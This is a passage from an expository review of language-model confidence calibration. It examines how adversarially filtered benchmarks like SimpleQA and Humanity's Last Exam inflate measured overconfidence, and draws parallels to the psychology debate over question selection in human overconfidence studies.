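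The CALIBER model did better. Its accuracy dropped by 24 points from mathematics to GPQA, but its ECE hardly changed. On TriviaQA, it was about as accurate as on GPQA, but its ECE was more than four times as high, so average accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration error. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers better on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.86, than on GPQA, with 0.73. The smaller 7-billion-parameter model had similar calibration errors on the two sets, 0.093 on GPQA and 0.082 on TriviaQA, so the gap may be specific to the larger model.

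Both models were poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.40 for the larger model and 0.30 for the smaller. Training on mathematics had still lowered the larger model's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.89 to 0.40.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) describes a similar failure in medicine. The researchers trained a model's confidence on one clinical dataset, using cases with varying amounts of evidence, and tested it on another. The model could still tell when the evidence was enough to settle a case, but its calibration did not transfer, because its confidence stayed close to the success rate on the first dataset.

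### When the ranking fails too

If only the overall level of confidence is wrong, some labelled questions from the new set are enough to correct it. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, report a case where this would not help. They studied systems that search the medical literature only when the model is unsure of its answer. As the confidence, they used the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely options. They call their measure calibration, but it is AUROC, which measures ranking. For the model Qwen2.5-32B, they found:

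| Question set | Options | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 3–10 | 81% | 0.89 |
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 4 | 72% | 0.78 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 10 | 15% | 0.51 |

Searching before every answer raised accuracy on MedXpertQA by 11 points, but the model's confidence did not help in deciding when to search. The researchers tried five ways to correct the confidence, including some existing methods designed for changes of domain, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.507.

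Part of the drop was unavoidable. MedXpertQA questions have ten options, so guessing alone gets 10% right. Suppose a model either knows an answer or picks at random. To get 14.8% right, it must know about 5% of the answers, and nearly two thirds of its right answers are lucky guesses. Its confidence could at best separate known answers from guesses, not lucky guesses from unlucky ones, which would limit its AUROC to about 0.68. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.94 for MedQA. Real models can also rule out some options, so these limits are rough. Qwen2.5-32B still scored well below both limits, and the gap was larger on MedXpertQA.

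She and her colleagues also tested five larger models on 200 questions from each set and concluded that the pattern holds for all of them, but their results are more mixed. The AUROC of Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 0.87 on MedQA to 0.61 on MedXpertQA, but it was also only 0.65 on MMLU-Pro, where the model got 93.5% right. Difficulty can't explain that lower score on MMLU-Pro, but chance might, because the model got only 13 of those questions wrong. Kimi-K2.6's AUROC was close to 0.5, the chance level, on all three sets, so it had little room to fall.

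### What the confidence follows

Yax and colleagues found that the confidence they trained followed accuracy near the training data and consistency (how concentrated the model's answers were on one option) elsewhere, which may explain why trained confidence gets worse on unfamiliar questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04), while the trained prediction had a correlation of 0.73, even on topics left out of the training data. The researchers trained each model on each of five datasets, tested it on all five, and checked whether its confidence correlated more with accuracy or with consistency.

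Models trained on arithmetic had confidence that followed accuracy more closely than consistency on other arithmetic questions, with a difference of 0.23 in correlation. On science and medical questions, the same models' confidence followed consistency more closely, by 0.14. Models trained on science or medicine had confidence that followed consistency more closely on every question set, including new topics from their own dataset. The less a test question resembled its 100 nearest training questions, the closer the confidence tended to be to consistency. Confidence came to follow consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

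One model trained on medical questions never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level, even on questions it almost always got wrong. If a model's confidence follows how consistently it gives the same answer, it can stay calibrated on a new question set only if its consistent answers are right as often there as on the old set. The study used small, compressed models that answered without reasoning, so its explanation may not hold for larger reasoning models. It also measured correlations, which would not detect confidence that is uniformly too high.

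Untrained confidence may not reflect a model's own abilities. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve each question from six benchmarks, yes or no. On the factual benchmarks, the replies mostly fitted a single scale of difficulty shared by all the models, with a different threshold for saying yes in each model. After adjusting for overall success rates, the researchers found that a model that said yes to a question was hardly more likely to do better on it than a model that said no. Mathematics appeared to be an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could.

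The link between confidence and success also collapsed when Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which all models agreed. The same models' confidence should therefore look informative on a benchmark with many obviously easy and obviously impossible questions, but may look close to useless on one without them. This result concerns ranking rather than calibration as defined here, because yes-or-no replies can't show how far a stated 80% would be from the truth.

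### Benchmarks differ in more than difficulty

Most of these studies compare whole benchmarks, and calibration can differ between benchmarks for reasons other than question difficulty, such as format. A model that picks the likelier of two options on a true-or-false question can't sensibly report less than 50% confidence, but with ten options it can report as little as 10%. Yax and colleagues made four-option and ten-option versions of the same questions, and comparing calibration on such pairs would separate the effect of format from that of content. HaluEval is a more extreme case, because the models judged answers supplied by the researchers instead of their own, so "accuracy" was 52% for every model. It was also the only one of the six sets where the prompt didn't ask for reasoning first.

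Grading also differs between question sets. Finlay and colleagues graded GPQA by matching the letter of the chosen option, but used a language model to judge answers to TriviaQA and SimpleQA. A judge that is too strict makes the model look overconfident, and one that is too lenient does the opposite. Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. If a model is right on 98% of questions with 98% confidence, but 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, its measured accuracy would be about 93% and it would seem overconfident by five points. Such errors matter most where models are nearly always right, so they may hide some of the underconfidence on easy sets.

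Rules for handling unusable responses also affect the results. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions for which all 11 models gave a response they could score, which cut the LSAT set from 230 puzzles to 86. If harder puzzles produced more unusable responses, the remaining puzzles were easier on average than the original set. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random choice with 25% confidence. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so refusals counted this way are calibrated by construction.

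LifeEval avoids most of these problems because its format and scoring never change. But it covers one narrow topic, and the model can judge each question's difficulty from the stated margin of error, a clue that users' questions rarely contain.

Even with a perfectly matched pair of benchmarks, researchers could not tell from the two ECEs whether a difference came from the mix of questions or from the model's accuracy on each kind. To find out, they would have to compare accuracy at the same confidence on the same kinds of questions in both sets. SimpleQA's makers chose its questions partly because existing models got them wrong, so researchers using it would also have to allow for that selection.

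## What happens when questions are kept because models fail them?

Keeping questions because models fail them makes the models look more overconfident, even if they were perfectly calibrated on all the questions that people wrote. Researchers call this method adversarial collection, and they use it because models soon answer nearly every question on an ordinary test correctly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models had scored above 90% on MMLU, which left little room to compare them.

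For TruthfulQA (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote questions that invite common misconceptions, tested them on GPT-3, and dropped most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 questions without testing them on the model.

### The collection rules

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions. The question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models to each question they drafted. They marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was incorrect. For most of the collection process, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, one came from GPT-3.5, to let in some easier questions.

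Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has a stricter rule. About three quarters of its questions need an exact answer, and these were kept only if every model on a panel got them wrong. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, while o1-mini and o1-preview tried only those without images. Phan and colleagues state the rule for multiple-choice questions differently in the main text, where the models had to do worse on average than random guessing, and in the appendix, where all but one of them had to fail.

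Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and that about 13,000 questions passed the filter and went to expert reviewers, who chose 2,700. The organisers then removed errors that the public reported and questions that were easy to look up, added some replacements, and settled on 2,500. They had offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper, so contributors had good reason to look for questions that models would fail.

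Newer tests use milder filters. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes CritPt v2, a physics test with 70 problems. Seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, and the firm's main index counts only the other 40.

### One failure in four tries

Take the questions that a model answers with a confidence of 0.8, and suppose that it gets 80% of them right. It tries each question four times, and the benchmark's makers keep the question if at least one try fails. The model then answers the kept questions again. Its new accuracy depends on how the successes were spread over the questions:

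| Chance of success on each try | Questions kept | Accuracy on a new try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every question | 59% | 0.80 |
| 1.0 on half the questions, 0.6 on the other half | 44% | 0.60 |
| 1.0 on 80% of the questions, 0 on the rest | 20% | 0 |

In the first row, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so 59% of the questions have at least one failure and are kept. Those failures are bad luck and don't change the chance of success on the next try, so the model is still calibrated. In the last row, the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. Only the questions it always gets wrong are kept, so its accuracy on them is zero, while its confidence is 0.8. In general, if p is the chance of success on a question, accuracy on the kept questions is the average of p(1 − p⁴) divided by the average of 1 − p⁴.

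HLE's rule usually lowers accuracy more than SimpleQA's. Suppose the chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that accuracy starts at 0.5. Requiring at least one failure in four tries, as SimpleQA does, lowers accuracy to 0.42, while requiring six failures in six tries, as HLE does, lowers it to 0.125.

Factual recall is closer to the last row than to the first. A model that has never learned the year of an obscure award still won't know it on a second try, although it may guess differently. The four models that tried every HLE question scored 2.7% to 8.0% on the finished benchmark. Phan and colleagues attribute these few successes to chance and say that the low scores are "partially by design". They ran models at a temperature of 0 where they could, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. If the filter used the same setting, the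 launch scores for these four models largely repeat the filter's results.

### Models outside the filter

Filtering questions by one model's failures affects another model's calibration only to the extent that the two models' errors are related. Suppose a second model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 right. The filtering model also gets 80 right, and the benchmark keeps the 20 it misses. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second model gets 16 of those 20 right and remains calibrated. If they miss exactly the same questions, it gets none right. If the filtering model misses 8 of the questions the second model gets right and 12 of those it gets wrong, the second model gets 8 of the 20 kept questions right, an accuracy of 0.4. These results follow from the selection formula, with the filtering model's failure as the selection event.

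Models seem to find the same questions hard. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) tested 29 models on HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions and found that one general factor dominated the results. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of right and wrong answers. This suggests that having different strengths gives another company's model limited protection against the filter. However, the study covers only questions that had already passed the filter, so it can't measure how strongly errors were related across everything contributors wrote.

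Wei and colleagues tested Claude models on SimpleQA to check whether the test was hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, so the test is hard for both. But this doesn't show how much the filter lowered Claude's score. The drop would be about 20 points if Claude would have answered 50% of the writers' unfiltered questions correctly, and zero if it would have answered 29% correctly.

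### The published calibration errors

HLE asks models to state a confidence with each answer and reports root-mean-square calibration error in percentage points. At launch, the results were:

| Model | Tried every question in the filter | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 |
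| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 82 |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% | 73 |

The last two models answered only the questions without images. Models that weren't used to filter the questions had an average error of about 80, compared with 86 for those that were. Grok 2 did about as badly as the models used for filtering.

When a model gets almost everything wrong, its calibration error is close to its mean confidence. GPT-4o's figures imply a mean confidence of roughly 80% to 90%. The grading instructions may have raised this somewhat, because they count a missing confidence as 100%.

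By August 2025, the calibration errors on Scale AI's leaderboard ranged from 34 to 89. Two models near the top had almost the same accuracy, 21.6% and 20.3%, but calibration errors of 72 and 34. Filtering the questions could explain this difference only if the more confident model was much more accurate on the questions that were removed. That is unlikely, since the two models scored about the same on the questions that were kept.

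*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on HLE's text-only questions in February 2026. Accuracy ranged from 20% for Grok 4.1 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, and calibration error ranged from 40 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 73 for Grok 4.1. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a much higher accuracy of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which had access to tools.

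HLE's makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. Artificial Analysis asks for a confidence with every answer, but its methodology lists accuracy as the only result it reports. A calibration error would be useful because current models are far better than the 2024 panel used to filter the original questions.

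### Should a model notice that a question is hard?

Phan and colleagues defend the calibration figures by arguing that low accuracy does not justify high confidence. They write that models, given how badly they do on HLE, "should be calibrated, recognizing their uncertainty". A model that gets 5% of the questions right could be calibrated by stating 5% confidence in each answer.

The argument is strong because many HLE questions look hard. One is about how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Even a model that can't answer correctly can recognize that few people would know the answer and that its own may be a guess. If a benchmark contained more questions like this, a model whose confidence reflected their difficulty would remain calibrated. The test would then be fair, and people who ask such questions need to know when an answer is a guess. Later models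 have also achieved lower errors on the same benchmark.

The defence covers only part of what the filter does. A model can tell from the text that contributors wrote hard questions. But the filter then kept only the questions that a panel of models had failed. If two questions look equally hard and the panel missed only one, a model can't tell from the wording which one was kept. Dawid's theorem about forecasters doesn't apply because it excludes selection that depends on the outcome. A model could be calibrated on all the hard questions that contributors wrote and still be overconfident on HLE.

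The number of attempts gives a rough idea of how much this selection could explain the launch results. About 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts failed to pass the filter, so even a panel model that answered all of those correctly would have had an accuracy of about 81% over all the attempts. If it had been calibrated over all the attempts, its mean confidence would also have been about 81%, and lower on the questions it got wrong. GPT-4o's mean confidence on the final questions was about 81% or higher, although it had the lowest score of the eight models at launch and its accuracy on the attempts was probably well below 81%.

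GPT-4o was therefore probably overconfident before any selection. For example, if it was right on 40% of the attempts, a calibrated GPT-4o would have had a mean confidence of at most about 40% on the questions that were kept, and selection would account for no more than half of the gap. These figures are rough because contributors may have submitted several versions of one question and the multiple-choice rule was looser.

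### How to separate selection from overconfidence

The most direct test of the filter's effect would compare filtered and unfiltered questions from the same writers. HLE's organisers could have sent expert reviewers a random sample of all the questions people tried to submit, including those the models answered correctly. That sample would measure a model's overconfidence on hard academic questions, and any further overconfidence on the filtered questions would come from selection.

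Testing a model outside the panel used to filter the questions can also help show what the filter selected. If the panel's overconfidence rises sharply from the unfiltered to the filtered questions and the outside model's rises only a little, the filter has mostly selected the panel's own mistakes. If both rise equally, it has selected questions that are hard for models in general. The comparison requires results on the unfiltered questions, because a difference on the filtered questions alone might only mean that the outside model is better or worse than the panel.

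TruthfulQA's two batches of questions come close to this design. The same authors wrote both batches on the same subject, and only the first was filtered. But they wrote the second after seeing what GPT-3 got wrong, so it probably still favors questions that GPT-3 fails somewhat.

An easier experiment would be to describe the filter in the prompt, which could state that six leading models had failed the question. A model that uses this information well should lower its confidence, and by more on questions where it would otherwise predict that other models succeed. If its confidence stays at 85%, not having been told about the filter is a poor explanation for its overconfidence.

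Wei and colleagues measured confidence in two ways on the SimpleQA questions. They first asked four OpenAI models to state their confidence, and all four consistently overstated it. They then asked each question 100 times and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. By this second measure, o1-preview was roughly calibrated, even though the filter had removed many questions that models find easy. Much of the error in its stated confidence therefore seems to come from how the model turns its uncertainty into a number.

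Selection can also distort the calibration of answer frequency. Suppose a model's answer frequency is perfectly calibrated, and a filter keeps a question only if at least one of four answers from the model is wrong. Among questions where the most frequent answer has a share of 0.95, the filter keeps 19% of those where that answer is right and nearly all of those where it is wrong. Accuracy on these questions therefore falls from 0.95 to 0.78. o1-preview may have avoided most of this effect because the filter for its test questions used other models' answers.

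### Wrong answer keys

A filter that keeps the questions models fail also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the filter. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts to submit a question to HLE had a wrong key. Nearly all of these 2,100 would pass, making up about 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to review. Reviewers could not catch every error, because they didn't have to check solutions that would take more than five minutes to verify.

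Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of HLE's public answers. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counted as disagreement. They argue that some questions depend on unpublished laboratory experience or an old paper that a single reviewer may not know. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 questions and estimated an error rate of about 3%. Google researchers later released SimpleQA Verified (2025), a set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, partly to remove incorrect labels.

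Errors in the answer key can't explain most of the calibration error at HLE's launch. If 15% of the answers in the key were wrong, a calibrated model with a confidence of 0.9 would look overconfident by about 13 points, but the calibration errors at launch were 73 to 89 points.

Zhai and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions with experts and answers from several models. They confirmed 668 questions, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the last two columns below cover only questions where they changed the question or the answer.

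| Model | Original accuracy | Original error | Accuracy after revision | Error after revision | Accuracy on changed questions | Error on changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 40 | 47% | 32 | 50% | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 45 | 43% | 36 | 52% | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 55 | 39% | 46 | 48% | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 56 | 48% | 49 | 49% | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 56 | 36% | 46 | 47% | 28 |
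| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% | 66 | 38% | 57 | 48% | 44 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 73 | 29% | 63 | 43% | 47 |

Revision lowered calibration error on the full set by 7 to 10 points, between an eighth and a fifth of the original error. Accuracy rose about a quarter as much on the full set as on the changed questions, which suggests that the changed questions make up about a quarter of the text-only set.

These changed questions come close to the missing experiment. A question with a wrong key passed the filter whether or not the models could solve it, so with the right key it resembles an unfiltered question from the same group of writers. Every model in the table was more accurate on these questions than on the revised benchmark as a whole, as expected if the questions had faced a weaker filter. Every model was also better calibrated on them, but calibration errors of 27 to 47 points remained. If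 the comparison is sound, a large part of the calibration error on HLE would persist without the filter.

Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give, which would understate the remaining errors. Careless writers may also have written easier questions, and a question with a rewritten statement differs slightly from the one the panel tried.

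### Easy questions that models sometimes fail

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, consists of tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) also used model failures to choose questions, giving each initial question to five models, four times each, and keeping it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They then built groups of four related questions around those they kept.

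The five best models still got 96% to 98% of single answers right. These rates are close to the first row of the four-tries table, where failures are mostly bad luck. If each of the five models had a 97% chance of success on every try, 46% of the questions would pass the filter, and accuracy on a new try would still be 97%. The same models averaged only 85.8% on a stricter score that requires consistent success across repeated tries and related questions.

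Leading models can therefore fail almost every question on one benchmark and almost none on another, even when similar filters produced both. Kelly and colleagues set out to measure reliability rather than calibration. But a model that stated 90% confidence in every answer would be underconfident by about seven percentage points on their exam, and would have been overconfident by more than 80 points on HLE at launch.

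### Training on filtered questions

If developers tried to fix overconfidence on HLE by training a model's confidence on similarly filtered questions, the model would become underconfident in ordinary use. In the earlier example of selection by correctness, the filter kept every wrong answer and a quarter of the right ones, which lowered accuracy from 80% to 50% on questions the model answered with 80% confidence. A model trained to be calibrated on the kept questions would learn to report 50% confidence. On the unfiltered questions, it would still be right 80% of the time, so it would be underconfident by 30 percentage points.

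A model might learn to lower its confidence only on questions that resemble HLE questions. This would reduce the harm on ordinary questions, but the model would still be too cautious when experts ask hard questions it can answer.

The training also would not protect the model from the next round of filtering. If benchmark makers collect new questions that the retrained model fails, they will again keep its mistakes and discard many of its successes. Unless its failures are pure chance, the model will look overconfident on the remaining questions, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated on the full set before filtering.

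## What did psychologists learn from the same dispute about quiz questions?

Psychologists learned that the way researchers choose questions can create much of the overconfidence they measure, though probably not all of it. The dispute was about a standard experiment in which a participant answers a question with two options, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and then states a confidence between 50% (a guess) and 100% (certainty).

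By the early 1980s, many such experiments had found people overconfident, though Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had reported in 1977 that this depended on difficulty. Their participants were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Most psychologists looked for the cause in people's minds. One theory was that people search their memory mainly for reasons that support the answer they have already chosen. Warnings and rewards did little to reduce overconfidence, so it looked like a stable flaw in human judgment.

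### Cities drawn at random

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, blamed the questions instead. In their theory, someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger looks for a cue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top national league. They found that when only one of two West German cities with over 100,000 inhabitants had such a team, that city was larger in 91% of pairs. A person who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the team, be 91% confident, and be calibrated on pairs drawn at random.

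Quiz writers, however, like questions with surprising answers. For example, almost everyone wrongly says that New York is farther north than Rome. Suppose a quiz writer starts with 100 pairs where the football cue applies, and keeps all nine where it misleads but only nine of the other 91. Someone who relies on the cue is as confident as before but now gets only half of the questions right.

The remedy came from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who had argued since the 1940s for what he called representative design, in which researchers sample the situations they test as carefully as they sample people. Gigerenzer and his colleagues knew of no earlier study of confidence that had drawn its general-knowledge questions at random from a defined population.

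They drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with over 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students about all 300 possible pairs. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. A second experiment used 97 new students and a new sample of 21 cities.

| Experiment | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Selected general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 |
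| First | Random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Second | Selected general knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | +15.4 |
| Second | Random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | +2.8 |

The small differences for the cities are averages across confidence levels. In the first experiment, students who said they were certain were right about 91% of the time on city pairs, compared with 72% on the selected questions. So students were still overconfident about city pairs at the top of the scale, but underconfidence at the bottom cancelled this out.

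The two sets also differed in topic, so the researchers picked 50 city questions as difficult as the 50 general-knowledge questions. Overconfidence returned, which suggests that the topic was not the cause. But this check can't separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, because the researchers made the city set harder by selecting questions that the students had often got wrong.

After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. In the first experiment, these estimates were about one too low on the selected set and about nine too low on the city sets. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this by a change of reference class. People judge a single answer by what they know about cities, but they judge their score by their experience of quizzes, which tend to be tricky. So someone can be calibrated on individual answers and still misjudge the total,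 or the reverse.

Peter Juslin reported a similar result in 1994. Participants got 62.8% right on questions people had picked informally and 76.2% on randomly drawn ones, where overconfidence was close to zero. The title of his paper attributes overconfidence to "informal experimenter-guided selection of almanac items".

### Were the random questions just easier?

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) pointed out that the students had answered 72% of the city questions correctly but only 53% of the others. Since people are usually more overconfident on harder sets, difficulty alone could explain the result. They drew pairs of US states at random and asked which had the larger population. Mean confidence was 75% and accuracy was 68%. When the questions were about voting rates or education levels, accuracy was only about 50% and overconfidence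 was greater.

Nobody had picked these pairs to mislead, so the simple version of the selection theory fails. A defender could reply that the theory predicts calibration only in an environment people know, and that few students have had much chance to learn which states have high voting rates. This reply is weaker for the questions about population.

Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, included about 25 sets of results that Juslin and two co-workers had compiled, all with randomly drawn questions. Average confidence across the sets matched average accuracy, but random sampling had not removed the hard-easy effect. Participants were overconfident on all five sets where accuracy was 65% or less, by an average of 7 percentage points, and underconfident on all four where it was above 78%, by an average of 5.

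Difficulty doesn't always predict overconfidence either. In a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, participants were less overconfident about upcoming basketball games than about general knowledge, although they got fewer of the games right. Gigerenzer and his colleagues saw this as support for their theory, because no experimenter can pick games for their surprising results before they are played. Brenner and his colleagues replied that researchers had found overconfidence in other predictions that nobody had selected, such as doctors' predictions of pneumonia and economists' forecasts of recession.

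They also found evidence of a flaw in judgment. They gave 39 students a short personality profile and asked them to predict how someone who fitted it had answered questions such as "Do you enjoy gambling?" The students' mean confidence was 72.1%, but their accuracy was 59.6%. Estimating the percentage of people with that profile who gave each answer, instead of predicting one person's, made almost no difference.

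The students seem to have relied on how well an answer fitted the profile and neglected how common it was in general. Other students estimated how common each answer was without seeing any profile, and they came closer to the real pattern of answers. Brenner and colleagues chose the questions to cover a wide range of activities, not at random, but they chose them before anyone answered, so they could not have kept only the questions with surprising answers.

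### How noise makes hard questions look overconfident

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) offers a third explanation, which requires neither misleading questions nor biased thinking. It assumes that people have a true judgment but report it with random error. Suppose a woman's private judgments are perfectly calibrated, but she randomly adds or subtracts 20 points when she writes them down. The scale runs from 50% to 100%, so she writes 50% for anything lower and 100% for anything higher.

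| True chance of being right | Reported confidence, equally often | Mean confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% or 70% | 60% | +10 |
| 60% | 50% or 80% | 65% | +5 |
| 70% | 50% or 90% | 70% | 0 |
| 80% | 60% or 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 70% or 100% | 85% | −5 |
| 100% | 80% or 100% | 90% | −10 |

This is a hard-easy effect, and noise alone produces it, because errors can only raise her report on the hardest questions and can only lower it on the easiest.

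The same answers look different when grouped by reported confidence. If the six kinds of question are equally common, she is right on 90% of the answers she gives with 100% confidence, 70% of those at 90%, and 60% of those at 50%. Her confidence now looks too extreme, but it looked too cautious when the answers were grouped by difficulty. Erev and his colleagues reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could show either overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the method of analysis. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly related, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other.

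Brenner and his colleagues replied that mean confidence minus accuracy does not depend on how researchers group the answers. In the example, the woman's mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so she is not overconfident overall. This reply works for a single balanced set but not for comparisons between sets, because a researcher who gave her only the hardest kind of question would find 10 points of overconfidence that came entirely from noise.

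Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, describe another artefact. Suppose participants have a mean confidence of 75% on each of four sets of questions, all drawn from a population of questions on which they would get 75% right. By luck, they get 70% right on two of the sets and 80% on the other two. The first two sets count as hard and show 5 points of overconfidence, while the other two count as easy and show 5 points of underconfidence. Researchers can avoid this artefact by measuring difficulty on half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half. LifeEval, a test in which language models guess ages at death, also avoids it, because its makers set the difficulty in advance and calculate the chance of being right.

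### Comparing sets of equal difficulty

By 2000 there were enough studies to test Griffin and Tversky's objection directly. Juslin, Winman and Olsson collected 95 sets of results with selected questions and 35 with questions drawn at random from a defined population.

| | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9 | 1 |
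| Average size of the difference, ignoring its sign (points) | 10 | 3 |

Participants were equally confident on both kinds of question set but got fewer of the selected questions right. One would expect this if question writers had favoured surprising answers and participants could not detect it from the wording.

The reviewers then matched selected and random sets on which fewer than 70% of the answers were correct. Average accuracy was 65% for both kinds, but overconfidence was 10 points on the 29 selected sets and 5 points on the 12 random ones. Selection therefore seems to account for about half of the overconfidence on hard selected sets. The other half also appears on random questions of the same difficulty, so Griffin and Tversky were partly right.

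The match is rough, because the studies also differed in topic and participants. The reviewers counted a question set as selected whenever the study did not describe random sampling, so some of the "selected" sets may have been close to random. That would make the measured effect of selection too small.

Juslin and colleagues also checked how much of the hard-easy effect on random questions was an artefact. In 17 data sets from their own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for noise at the ends of the scale and for luck in the questions, it fell by only 2.0 points. They conclude that the real effect is modest, but the margin of error was 2.7 points either way, so the data fit both no effect and a fairly large one. They also advise caution because each correction depends on assumptions and the errors can add up.

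### Questions that most people get wrong

So far the dispute was about whether confidence was too high. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, found that the choice of questions also affects whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. He gave 120 students 138 two-option questions from five tasks, including general knowledge, geography and comparing the lengths of lines. He then dropped 14 questions to balance the set, leaving 62 that most students got right and 62 that most got wrong.

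| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 70.0% | 68.6% | 0.60 |
| Most people wrong | 69.8% | 31.0% | 0.43 |
| All | 69.9% | 49.8% | 0.52 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. On the questions that most people got wrong, mean confidence was 70.8% for those who chose the wrong answer and 66.6% for those who chose the right one. Koriat sorted the questions by the students' own answers, which partly produced the difference in accuracy. The sorting did not produce the higher confidence in wrong answers, because he did not use confidence to sort the questions. He also found this pattern in 16 earlier experiments, including five by other researchers who had identified most of the misleading questions in advance.

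Koriat attributes the reversal to cues that people share. When asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, most people think of the same facts, that Sydney is larger and more famous. The more consistently such facts favour one answer, the more people choose it and the more confident they are. In everyday life the popular answer is usually right, so confidence is a useful guide. Yax and his colleagues found something similar in language models, which were more confident on unfamiliar questions when they gave the same answer more consistently.

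This is worse than the selection by correctness described earlier, where higher confidence still went with higher accuracy. That filter kept or dropped each answer separately, whereas Koriat selected whole questions and kept everyone's answers to them, including those of the few who were right but unsure. Lowering everyone's confidence would reduce overconfidence on such questions, but it would not make the confident answers more reliable than the hesitant ones. Benchmark makers who keep the questions that most models fail also select whole questions.

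Koriat warns readers to "beware of a representative design". A random sample of everyday questions shows how well confidence predicts accuracy in everyday life, but it contains few questions that most people get wrong, so it can hide what confidence is based on. In one of his earlier studies, participants bet money on their answers to questions that most people get wrong. They bet more on their wrong answers than on their right ones, and lost money.

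### What counts as a representative set?

The evidence shows that random sampling doesn't guarantee calibration, and that difficulty doesn't explain all of the overconfidence on selected questions. It is less clear how much of the remaining overconfidence comes from flawed judgment and how much from noise. A more basic problem is that "drawn at random" has little meaning until someone specifies the set of questions to draw from.

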